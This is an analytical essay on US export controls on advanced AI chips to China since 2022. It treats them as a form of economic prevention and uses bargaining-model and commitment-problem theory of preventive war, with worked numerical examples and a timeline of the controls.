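# Chip Export Controls as Economic Prevention: Power Shifts, Commitment Problems and the Risk of War

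## Preventive war, the commitment problem and the US chip controls

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger, rather than to head off an imminent attack. It expects that in ten or twenty years the rival will win a war it would lose today, or get its way by threatening one, so it prefers to fight now. The idea is at least as old as Thucydides, who traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this raised in Sparta. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold back China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) without fighting, by withholding the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. I will call this policy chip denial. It looks like an alternative to preventive war, but it might also cause one.

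A preemptive war, by contrast, answers an attack thought to be imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, because Iraq was years away from a bomb. Politicians often blur the two words, partly because international lawyers who accept striking first at all mostly limit it to imminent attacks. The difference in timing matters more here than the law, because a preemptive motive passes with the crisis that produced it, while a preventive motive lasts as long as the rival looks set to gain and can be present even when relations are calm.

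The best-known account of why such gains are dangerous is power transition theory. A. F. K. Organski, in *World Politics* (1958), described the international system as a hierarchy led by a dominant state whose rules suit it and its friends. He thought a great war most likely when a large challenger, unhappy with those rules, draws close to the dominant state in power, and he expected the challenger to start it. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), paid more attention to the dominant state. He argued that holding its position costs more each decade and its means do not keep up, so it must cut its commitments, find new resources or strike the challenger while it still can. War is not automatic in either account. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, and Organski's followers explain this by saying that the Americans had little quarrel with the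 existing order. But neither account explains why a change in relative power would lead to war instead of a deal, when war is such a wasteful way to renegotiate who gets what.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose two neighbours, North and South, both claim a river valley. North is stronger today. South knows it would probably lose a war, so it lets North have three quarters of the valley. Both prefer this to war, because fighting would badly damage them both. But South's factories are growing fast, and in ten years South will be stronger and able to demand three quarters for itself.

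South does not want to be attacked in the meantime, so it offers never to ask for more than its quarter of the valley if North leaves it alone. North would gladly accept if it could count on the promise. South's leaders may mean every word, but in ten years they or their successors will have a reason to ask for more and the strength to get it, and no court or police force stands above the two countries to hold South to the old bargain. South could try to compensate North in advance by handing over the whole valley now, but even that may not be enough. Ten years of the whole valley, followed by a quarter of it forever, can be worth less to North than a good chance of winning the valley outright and keeping it. If so, North attacks, though both countries would have done better if South had been able to bind itself to its promise.

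In a commitment problem, a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will have reason to break it later and nobody can enforce it. Political scientists use "power shift" for the expected change in each side's chance of winning a war, and so in what each can demand in peace. North is the declining power and South the rising power, but North's decline is relative, and it may be getting richer every year.

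The argument is uncomfortable because neither side is stupid, bloodthirsty or mistaken about the facts. Not every power shift leads to war, however. If South grew slowly, North could give up a field or two each year, and no single year's loss would be worth a war. The bargaining model of war states this formally as an exact condition on how large and sudden the shift must be to cause war. North would have no reason to attack if something prevented the shift or made South's promise enforceable.

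### Why chips count as power

Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, comes from specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, cite a report that the first ChatGPT was trained on 10,000 of the most advanced chips then on sale. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's claim to have matched ChatGPT with about 2,000 weaker chips, which suggests that the number of chips is only a rough guide to AI capability.

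The link between advanced chips and weapons is fairly indirect. Bradford and colleagues point out that the newest iPhone may use chips of the 3-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips), while the latest American stealth fighter still has 90-nanometre parts some twenty years old. The case for denial therefore rests mainly on what large amounts of computing let a state do, rather than on the chips inside its weapons. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the US Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the first controls, listed the production of weapons of mass destruction, faster and more accurate military decisions, planning and logistics, autonomous military systems, and human rights abuses. Many people also expect AI to drive economic growth, and a richer state can buy more of every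 kind of weapon. Chips also appeal to a government worried about a power shift because a few companies in friendly countries make them.

American firms lead in designing the chips and supply much of the design software. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the best ones. The Dutch company ASML builds the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Japan's Tokyo Electron sells tools for etching wafers and depositing material on them. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, regard this equipment as perhaps the truest chokepoint in the competition. Since 2019, China has been unable to buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, has nonetheless reached 7 nanometres by exposing each wafer several times on older machines, and reportedly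 5 nanometres at low yields and high cost.

Washington does not own most of this chain, so it relies partly on allied governments and partly on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. For example, according to the think tank CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the Commerce Department claimed authority over the Dutch company ASML's machines until the Netherlands brought in comparable controls. But allied cooperation has had gaps. Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again the year after, according to Esposito and Sergi. China also has a chokepoint in the rare earth metals that the defence, car and semiconductor industries need.

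### The controls from 2022 to 2026

- 7 October 2022: the Commerce Department issued two rules. Exporters now needed a licence to send China advanced computing chips, goods for supercomputers, or equipment for factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, with similar lines for memory chips. Where the factory had a Chinese owner, officials would start from a presumption of refusal.
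- 2023 and 2024: the department refined and widened the rules. It also put 154 Chinese companies on its Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods) in 2023 and 264 in 2024, by CSIS's count, against an average of 50 a year from 2019 to 2022. Many of these listings punished firms for getting around controls on Russia.
- January and May 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
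- June 2025: after a spring of tariffs, a Chinese halt to rare earth exports and new American curbs on chip design software, the two governments made a deal. China would license rare earths again. The United States would lift its new curbs and allow licensed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had aimed at the Chinese market.
- September to October 2025: Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, and two weeks later Beijing answered with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both then suspended these measures for a year.
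- 8 December 2025: President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% to the US government, as a legal summary on JD Supra records. The formal change came on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker had sent to customers in the United States.
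- 19 November 2026: a rule against renting took effect. Chinese firms had been using American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip speed. That is roughly 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
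- December 2026: Congress came close to writing tighter controls into law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported, from unnamed sources, that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have exporters track where their chips end up, and the Match Act would squeeze sales of chipmaking tools by American allies. The defence act itself had still to pass.

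Morrison Foerster sees a clear tightening over the four years, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems right about the rules, but they do not determine how many chips reach China. Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, or about a quarter, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Approval did not guarantee delivery, partly because Beijing had restricted H200 imports to push its companies towards Chinese processors. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, which cites Reuters. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips but did not explain why, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI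 chips to China despite US approval*. By the end of 2026 both governments were therefore limiting the trade, the US to keep China behind and China to end its dependence on the US.

### Prevention by trade restriction

If South's factories in the valley example run on machines that only North and its friends can build, North can stop selling the machines instead of attacking or waiting. Economic prevention means using trade restrictions in this way, for the same purpose as a preventive war, which is to keep a rival from becoming as strong as it otherwise would.

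Economic prevention differs from a conventional sanction, which comes with a demand. The United States and its partners imposed economic sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, then eased them under the 2015 agreement in return for limits on that programme. Such sanctions succeed when the target would rather comply than keep suffering, and the sender can then lift them. Economic prevention aims to keep the target weak, so a control can succeed for decades without any change in the target's conduct. The target therefore has no obvious way to earn relief, short of ceasing to be a plausible rival.

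The October 2022 package contained both kinds. If Beijing held up American checks on how a Chinese company was using its imports, that company would go onto a warning list after 60 days, and the Commerce Department could move it to the Entity List after 60 more. Beijing could avoid this by letting the inspectors in. The announcement offered no similar way to avoid the controls on advanced chips and tools, because Washington objected to what China could do with them.

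The January 2026 rule allowed some chip sales to China, but it contains the plainest official statement of a preventive aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule's conditions are meant to keep the buyer's advanced computing from overtaking the "capabilities or supply capacity" of the United States, which is a concern about relative power. The cap on sales, set at half of US shipments, follows the same reasoning because it ties what China may buy to what Americans have already bought, though it does not limit the chips China makes itself. In the bureau's press release, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, gave a different reason, saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

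Other decisions fit economic prevention badly. CSIS objects that the H20 deal of June 2025 turned a security measure into a bargaining chip, which earlier administrations had avoided, and that allies and adversaries now have reason to doubt the purpose of the controls. Taking a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales looks more like a toll than prevention or coercion. If Washington will trade chips for rare earths, China can bargain for access and the power shift resumes, but if Washington will never trade them, no Chinese concession can end the controls. Beijing has mostly assumed the second, and CSIS notes that it saw the 2022 controls as an attempt to hobble its technological rise. The AI Overwatch Act, now before Congress, could confirm that view. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explained that the Act could make it harder for future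 administrations to loosen the restrictions.

Denial might remove the United States' motive for using force, or it might only postpone the decision. It could leave China weaker than it would otherwise have become, slow its rise, or delay the same rise to a later date. North's reasons for attacking in the valley would be different in each case. Denial might also give China a motive for force that it did not have before. A government that watches a stronger rival cut off something it depends on, and sees no promise from that rival it could rely on, may conclude that its own odds will never be better than they are now.

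## How an expected shift in power can lead to war

War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee how a war between them would probably end should be able to agree on something close to that result and avoid the damage. Strikes raise the same puzzle, since they cost workers and employers money and often end in a deal that both could have signed at the start. The political scientist Robert Powell draws this parallel in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. The bargaining model of war makes the puzzle precise, and the quarrel between North and South over the river valley shows how the model works.

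Suppose the valley yields benefits worth 1 every year, forever, and the two states must divide each year's yield. A benefit next year counts for a little less than the same benefit today, so the model has a discount factor, δ (delta). A benefit of 1 next year is worth δ now, 1 the year after is worth δ², and so on. If δ is 0.98, all the valley's benefits, present and future, are worth 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 today.

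In any year, either state can go to war instead of accepting a division. The winner takes the whole valley for all future years. South, the rising state, wins with probability p, and North, the declining state, wins with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, war costs North kA and South kB, each expressed as a share of the valley's total value, so a cost of 0.10 equals five years' yield. Each state's deaths, ruined factories and lost trade are combined into a single number, which is a drastic simplification. Both governments know all the figures, and neither is mistaken about the other.

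In the example, South has a 0.30 chance of winning a war today and will have a 0.60 chance after the power shift. Each side's cost of war is 0.10. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China. Powell has conceded that plausible values are extremely hard to find for such simple models.

### Why steady power leaves room for a deal

Suppose for now that South's chance of winning will stay at 0.30. If South fights, it can expect 0.30 of the valley's value minus its cost of 0.10, or 0.20, so it will accept any permanent share above 0.20. North can expect 0.70 minus 0.10, or 0.60, so it will accept any division that leaves South less than 0.40. Both sides therefore prefer to war any share for South between 0.20 and 0.40, including the quarter that South accepted in the original story.

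In symbols, the bargaining range runs from p − kB to p + kA. Its width is kA + kB, the total cost of war, so a range exists whenever that total is above zero, however lopsided the balance of power is. If South's chance of winning were 0.80, the range would run from 0.70 to 0.90, and North would do better to concede most of the valley than to fight for it.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and asked what could stop rational leaders from reaching one. He found essentially two obstacles. One is private information: each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to mislead. In his notes on the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Fearon cites historians who describe Russian contempt for the Japanese army, one of whom suggests that Japanese secrecy may have contributed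 to it. The other obstacle is the commitment problem.

Private information does not explain every war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. Britain and France were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and offered him increasing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. If uncertainty had been the only problem, learning more should have helped them find the right offer. Instead, after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain that no offer it was willing to make would satisfy him, and went to war. To study cases like this, Powell uses models in which all sides have complete information, so any war must have another cause.

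Powell argues that a dispute over something that cannot be divided, such as a holy city, is also a commitment problem. Fearon allowed that indivisibility could in principle explain a war. Powell answers that the two states could draw lots for the city, weighted by their chances of winning a war, and the loser would keep its army and its other cities. He compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial. The states may still fight because the one that lost the draw could refuse to hand over the city.

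A bargaining range does not quite guarantee peace, even when power is steady. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) models war as a costly form of bargaining and shows that fully informed states may still fight. Powell considers such explanations weak, because the same models also contain peaceful outcomes that both sides would prefer, and it is unclear why rational states would end up fighting instead. An expected shift in power can cause a worse problem by leaving no peaceful outcome that both states would stick to.

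### When no offer is enough

Now suppose that South's chance of winning will jump from 0.30 to 0.60 next year. If North fights today, at the old odds, it expects 1 − p1 − kA of the valley's value, where p1 is South's chance today. That is 0.60 of the value, or 30 out of 50.

Even the most generous offer South could make is worth less to North than war. This year South can give North the entire yield, worth 1. From next year on, South will be able to secure p2 − kB = 0.50 of the valley's value by fighting, where p2 is its new chance of winning, so it will not settle for less than half. The valley's value from next year on is 50, so North can get at most 25, which is worth 24.5 today because it starts a year late. Together with this year's yield, peace is worth at most 25.5 to North, against 30 for war, so North attacks.

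The general condition comes from writing the same comparison in shares of the total. One year's yield is a share of 1 − δ.

- War now gives North 1 − p1 − kA.
- Peace gives North at most (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p2 + kB), which simplifies to 1 − δ(p2 − kB).
- North therefore prefers war whenever **δ(p2 − kB) > p1 + kA**.

With the example's numbers the left side is 0.98 × 0.50, or 0.49, and the right side is 0.40.

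War gives North 30 and South 10, and destroys 10. Both would do better with a permanent split of 0.70 to 0.30, which would give them 35 and 15, but nobody could hold South to it a year later, when South could get 25 by fighting.

South can give up at most everything it has today. It would be willing to give up more, since even after handing over a whole year's yield it would be far better off than if it fought a war now. But the rest of its wealth lies in the future, and it can only promise to hand that over. North is 4.5 short in the example, so South would need to hand over four and a half years' yield on top of this year's, immediately and irreversibly. A country with a large enough stock of gold or other treasure could perhaps do this. The two states might also bargain over the shift itself, as Thomas Chadefaux has argued. For instance, South could agree not to build what would make it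 stronger.

Another way to see the condition is to add up what each state can secure by force. North can secure 0.60 of the valley today. South will be able to secure 0.50 next year, which is worth 0.49 today. The total is 1.09, but the whole valley is worth only 1, so at least one state must get less than it could secure by force.

### Checking the condition against Powell

Powell (2004) reaches the same result in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, with slightly different notation. Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, d is the declining state's cost of war and r is the rising state's. The declining state fights if δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr. This becomes the condition above if we replace Δ with p2 − p1, d with kA and r with kB, then collect terms. In the example, the left side is 0.294 and the right side is 0.204. The difference is 0.09, the same as between 0.49 and 0.40.

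In the 2006 article, war instead destroys a fraction d of the prize, so a state that expects to win more also expects to lose more. In the present notation, kA is d(1 − p1) and kB is d × p2. If war destroys a fifth of the valley, which is the same total cost as before, the comparison becomes 0.47 against 0.44. North still attacks, but the margin is smaller because South, which has the larger claim, now bears more of the damage.

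Powell's 2006 article also states the condition in plain words. War becomes unavoidable when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states would save by not fighting. In the example, what South can secure for itself rises from 10 today to 24.5 next year (in today's value). That shift of 14.5 exceeds the surplus of 10 (50 − 30 − 10). When the states care almost as much about next year as about this one, North attacks if South's chance of winning will rise by more than the total cost of war. Here the chance rises by 0.30 and war costs 0.20.

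War therefore occurs only if the shift is large, the costs of fighting are low, or both. If South's chance of winning rose only to 0.50, the left side would be 0.392 and South could buy peace. If war cost each side 0.20 instead of 0.10, South could buy peace even with the full shift to 0.60. And if South's own cost of war exceeded anything it could win, its threat to fight would be empty even after the shift, which matters a great deal between nuclear powers.

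Patience makes war more likely here, although people usually expect patient states to cooperate more easily because they value a continuing good relationship. If δ were 0.75 instead of 0.98, one year's yield would be a quarter of the value of the valley's whole future, and North would take the bribe and stay at peace. With δ at 0.98, one year's yield is only a fiftieth of that value, which is too little to compensate North for permanently worse odds.

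The condition is sufficient for war but not necessary, because it assumes that South will take only 0.50 after the shift, the least it could be expected to accept. If South could dictate terms, it would take up to 0.70 and leave North just enough to prevent a war. North would then expect a worse future and would attack over much smaller shifts. If South always took as much as it could without causing a war, a rise from 0.30 to 0.31 would be enough, because a year of the whole valley followed by South's harshest terms is worth 29.9 to North, and war is worth 30. Real negotiations fall between these extremes, so the size of shift that peace can survive depends partly on how hard the stronger state is expected to bargain.

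### Rises that take years

The shift in the example happens in a single year, which is rare. Let p1 still be South's chance today and pn its chance after n years of peace, so that pn is the same as p2 when n is 1. South can now offer the whole yield for n years in a row, which is a much better bribe. After that North can again hope for at most what South could not take by force. The same algebra as before shows that peace fails if, for some number of years n,

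δ^n(pn − kB) > p1 + kA.

Suppose South's chance of winning still goes from 0.30 to 0.60, but takes longer to get there.

| Years the rise takes | δ^n(pn − kB) | p1 + kA | Can South buy peace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.400 | No |
| 5 | 0.452 | 0.400 | No |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.400 | No |
| 12 | 0.392 | 0.400 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.334 | 0.400 | Yes |

The ten-year case is close to the original story, in which South offered North the whole valley until South caught up. Having the whole valley for ten years and half of it afterwards is worth 0.591 of the total to North, slightly less than the 0.60 it can expect from war. If South took two more years to catch up, the offer would be worth more to North than war. Chip denial is an attempt to change this inequality by reducing pn or increasing n.

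Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, studied a model with no limit on how many periods a shift may take and found that war follows under a wider range of conditions than earlier work had shown. He concluded that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist. Suppose South's chance of winning rises by only two percentage points a year but keeps rising for thirty years, from 0.30 to 0.90. The one-year condition is far from met, since the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.40. When the whole thirty-year shift is counted, the left side is 0.44, and no series of concessions can keep the peace.

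In 2004 Powell recalled his earlier suggestion that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way. Krainin's result answers that doubt, and he presents it as a link between the commitment problem and the long-term, growth-driven shifts that Organski and Gilpin had in mind. But it is a result about a model, and the costs of war matter as much as before. If war cost each side 0.20 in the thirty-year example, the comparison would be 0.38 against 0.50, and South could again make concessions large enough to prevent war.

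Krainin also found that a shift may cause war only after a delay. In the example, one year of the whole valley compensates North for a fall of at most about 0.8 of a percentage point in its chance of winning. If South's chance rises by half a point a year for five years, North does better to accept the payments than to attack. But if everyone expects South's chance to leap from 0.325 to 0.60 after that, North will take five years of payments and attack just before the leap. A long peace during a rival's rise is therefore weak evidence that the rise is safe, particularly if a new technology could suddenly speed it up.

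### Does war settle the question?

War is attractive to North in the model partly because the model assumes that war permanently removes the loser as a contender. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. If South survived the war, it could grow again, and North would again have no reason to trust its promises. They instead model war as a series of battles, with opportunities to settle throughout.

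A state has a stronger motive for preventive war if it can destroy its rival's capacity for good than if it can only set it back. If victory gave North secure control of the valley for only ten years, North would be sure of about 18% of the valley's value rather than all of it, and the case for attacking would be much weaker. Few wars between large countries have been final. Germany lost the First World War and was strong enough to start another one twenty-one years later. A limited war against a country of China's size almost certainly would not be final either.

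A decisive war can also be attractive because the winner no longer needs an army to guard against the loser. The basic model leaves out the cost of staying armed. Powell (2006) points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. With war costs of 0.10 each, this happens once the two states together spend more than a fifth of the valley's yield on armies that a decisive war would make unnecessary. This motive does not depend on a shift in power, so slowing a rival's rise would not remove it if doing so also led to a permanent and expensive arms race.

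### Shifts that a state brings about itself

So far, South's rise has been something that both states see coming and neither chooses. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts come from a state's own military investments, such as a weapons programme. This changes the argument, because a state that chooses to become stronger can also be deterred from doing so.

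If North can see perfectly whether South is investing, there is no war. North would attack as soon as South started, before the investment paid off, and South would get 0.20 from that war instead of about 0.30 in peace. South therefore does not arm and power does not shift, but only because of the threat of war.

If South can arm in secret, it may be tempted to present North with the finished result. Knowing this, North may attack without conclusive evidence. As a rough illustration, suppose the two states divide the valley according to their chances of winning a war, so that North gets 0.70 of it now and 0.40 if South secretly raises its own chance to 0.60. War now is worth 0.60 to North, while waiting is worth 0.70 if South is not arming and about 0.41 if it is. North does better to attack once it thinks there is more than about a 34% chance that South is arming. At 35%, South is still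 almost twice as likely to be innocent as to be arming. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

Inspections and other ways of making investment visible could prevent a war between states that suspect each other of arming, but they would not address a rise in power that comes from ordinary economic growth, which everyone can already see. AI combines features of both cases. Data centres are large and hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell from outside what a government is running in them, and civilian firms use the same chips and electricity.

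### What leaders expect

North acts on its forecast of South's power, and such forecasts are often wrong. Standard models usually assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty: When Power Shocks Do Not Create Commitment Problems* instead assumes that they estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. In its model, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict.

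The example shows part of the reason. If South openly offers North everything it has this year, and North thinks the shift to 0.60 has an even chance of happening, North should accept. War becomes the better choice only if North is about 70% sure of the shift, compared with 34% in the secret arming case. The threshold is higher because South is willing to offer more when it is growing openly. If it were hiding a weapons programme, large concessions would give North a reason to wonder what they were for.

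The theory is also hard to test because it depends on forecasts. Powell wrote in 2004 that the most direct evidence for this kind of commitment problem came from American legislatures, where a party that expects to lose power will lock in its policies while it can. Power there changes hands quickly and visibly. For wars, *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that researchers need to measure what leaders expected as well as how power actually changed. A government may have gone to war over a rival's rise that would never have happened, or stayed at peace because it did not notice one that did.

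## Which state expects to lose power, and how much

In the river valley, everyone can see that North is the declining state, but the chip case has no obvious equivalent. American firms lead in AI, and the United States and its friends control most of the supply chain, but Washington imposed the controls because it worried about China's growth. Although China's economy has grown faster than America's for four decades, its leaders have to consider that AI could leave them behind permanently.

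On the American-decline reading, the United States is North. It leads today but expects China's size to shift power toward China in the long run, and it withholds chips to limit China's future chance of winning a war. Gilpin expected this sort of behaviour from a dominant state whose position is getting harder to maintain. The United States then has the motive to attack, and successfully denying China chips should weaken that motive.

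On the Chinese-decline reading, China is North. AI will soon put the United States further ahead, and China needs compute to keep up. By withholding chips, the United States adds to its own relative rise and removes one of China's ways to limit the damage. China then has the motive to attack, and withholding chips strengthens that motive.

Both readings could be right about different periods. An official in Washington might expect the United States to be stronger in 2035 and weaker in 2060, and an official in Beijing might agree. The danger is greater if the two governments disagree about the same period. Suppose each thinks its chance of winning a war is 0.50 today and will fall to 0.20 next year. With war costs of 0.10 each and δ at 0.98, each expects 0.40 of the prize from fighting now and at most about 0.31 from peace. Both would rather fight, even though they agree about today's odds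 and at least one must be wrong about next year's. Standard models exclude this case because they assume both states have the same forecast.

### When decline tempts a state to act

Relative decline is common and preventive war is rare, so decline alone cannot explain much about why such wars happen. Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), treated prevention as one motive among several that may lead to a war, rather than as a type of war. The strength of the motive depends on the size and speed of the expected decline, and especially on whether leaders expect the rival to overtake their state. It also depends on how likely they think a later war is, how confident they are of winning now, and how willing they are to gamble.

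A state can have a motive for preventive war without starting one. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first bomb test in October 1964. They decided against it, partly because some officials judged that a small Chinese arsenal would change the military balance very little.

Dale Copeland made a narrower claim in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), that major wars are usually started by a strong military power that expects a deep decline and sees no other way to stop it. He distinguished military power from economic power, and both from potential power, which is the population, raw materials and technology from which a state can build the others later. A state with a very strong army but less potential power than its rival has the most to fear, because it cannot reverse its decline through growth. Germany in 1914 is one of his main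 cases. It had the best army in Europe, but Russia had more than twice its population, and German leaders expected Russia's army and railway programme to make it too strong to defeat by about 1917. Historians still dispute how much of the war this fear explains.

Copeland also thought the number of great powers matters. If there are several, an attacker may end up fighting more than one of them, so it needs to be much stronger than any single rival. A declining state with only one rival may risk war even if the two are equal or it is somewhat weaker.

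A declining state may also stop short of war and take a harder line that slows its decline but makes a crisis more likely to escalate. Copeland interprets American containment of the Soviet Union after 1945 this way. Chip denial resembles such a policy, so the controls are some evidence for the American-decline reading.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), by two RAND researchers, applies these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. It develops a set of variables for judging the danger. The AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four that matter most: the nature of the expected power shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable, including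 extreme demands the rival might make once it is stronger. The list is close to Levy's but puts more weight on whether force would achieve anything, which is a serious question when the target is a country's computing industry.

### What Washington said the controls were for

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest account of the policy on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first controls. He said that the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that in foundational ones such as advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also cited Russia, whose army was short of chips after its invasion of Ukraine, as proof that export controls could be used for more than prevention, to impose costs on an adversary and gradually wear down its forces.

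The change of aim matters for the theory because a steady lead would be enough if the United States feared only that China would overtake it. A lead that grows as large as possible shifts power towards the United States and leaves China relatively weaker. An American could therefore hear the speech as a plan to avoid decline, while a Chinese listener could hear a plan to impose decline on China.

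The National Security Strategy, which the White House published five days after the controls, suggests that the United States expected to lose power relative to China. It called China the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the power to do it. Other officials played down the aim of the controls. In April 2023 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that Washington did not design its security measures to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. A week later Sullivan described the controls as tailored measures covering a narrow slice of technology, and denied that they were a blockade. But in December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo flatly told a defence audience that China could not have the most advanced chips.

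The Trump administration has put more emphasis on winning. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it set a goal of unquestioned and unchallenged technological dominance and called denying adversaries advanced compute a matter of both security and geostrategic competition. The same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling China the weaker H20 chip by saying Chinese developers would become addicted to American technology. The stated aim of both policies, withholding chips to keep a rival weak and selling them to keep it dependent, is a lasting American advantage.

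Some people outside government have been more explicit. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that if China could not obtain millions of chips, the United States and its allies might take a commanding and long-lasting lead. He meant this as an argument for the controls, but it is also the forecast that would most worry a Chinese planner.

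### What Beijing says it fears

Chinese leaders have often talked like the leaders of a rising power. In January 2021 Xi Jinping told senior officials that time and momentum were on China's side. Their statements about technology are less confident. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government said China's military faced risks from "technology surprise" and a widening technological generation gap.

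In March 2023, after the chip controls, Xi accused the United States by name, which he had rarely done before. He said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China, and that this had brought severe challenges to its development. According to the Chinese account of a phone call in April 2024, he warned Biden that China would not sit back and watch if the United States insisted on holding back China's high-tech industry and depriving the country of its right to development.

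Both statements are complaints about being kept from growing, not descriptions of an approaching military defeat. Officials also choose such words for effect, since a government has reasons to exaggerate a grievance and to hide a weakness. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, reports that by most accounts of official Chinese thinking, Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage coming. They regard the competition as gradual and think putting AI to use across the economy matters as much as having the best model. They also see long-term advantages in open-source models, which are less powerful but could spread Chinese AI around the world.

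Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, suggests that China might be fairly relaxed about an American lead. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he writes that Beijing might prefer to be a fast follower, letting the Americans reach AGI first and concentrating on using the technology better. Attacking American AI would then be counterproductive, because China would want to copy it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

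However, a fast follower still needs compute to run what it copies, so denying it chips makes that strategy harder. If Chinese leaders are calm because they expect to catch up later, tighter controls could weaken that expectation and make them less calm.

### How well each reading fits the conditions

| Condition for a preventive war | United States as declining power | China as declining power |
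|---|---|---|
| The decline will be deep | Uncertain, since China's growth has slowed | Only if AI brings very large advantages |
| The decline looks irreversible | Less so than in 2020 | Unclear, since China has a large industrial base |
| The state is strong enough to attack now | Strong worldwide, less so near China's coast | Strong near its own coast, weaker elsewhere |
| It expects a hostile rival | Yes | Yes |
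| It has milder options | Chip denial, alliances, investment | Its own chips, rare earth controls, copying |
| Force would solve the problem | Very doubtful | Very doubtful |

The view that the United States expects to decline relative to China has weakened since the controls began. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about three quarters the size of America's in 2021 and less than two thirds by 2024, and its population has been shrinking since 2022. China still has far more manufacturing than the United States and about four times as many people, so Copeland's worry about America's smaller base still applies. But it is now harder to defend a forecast that China will steadily overtake the United States, and a state that expects the gap to stop closing has little reason to fight over it.

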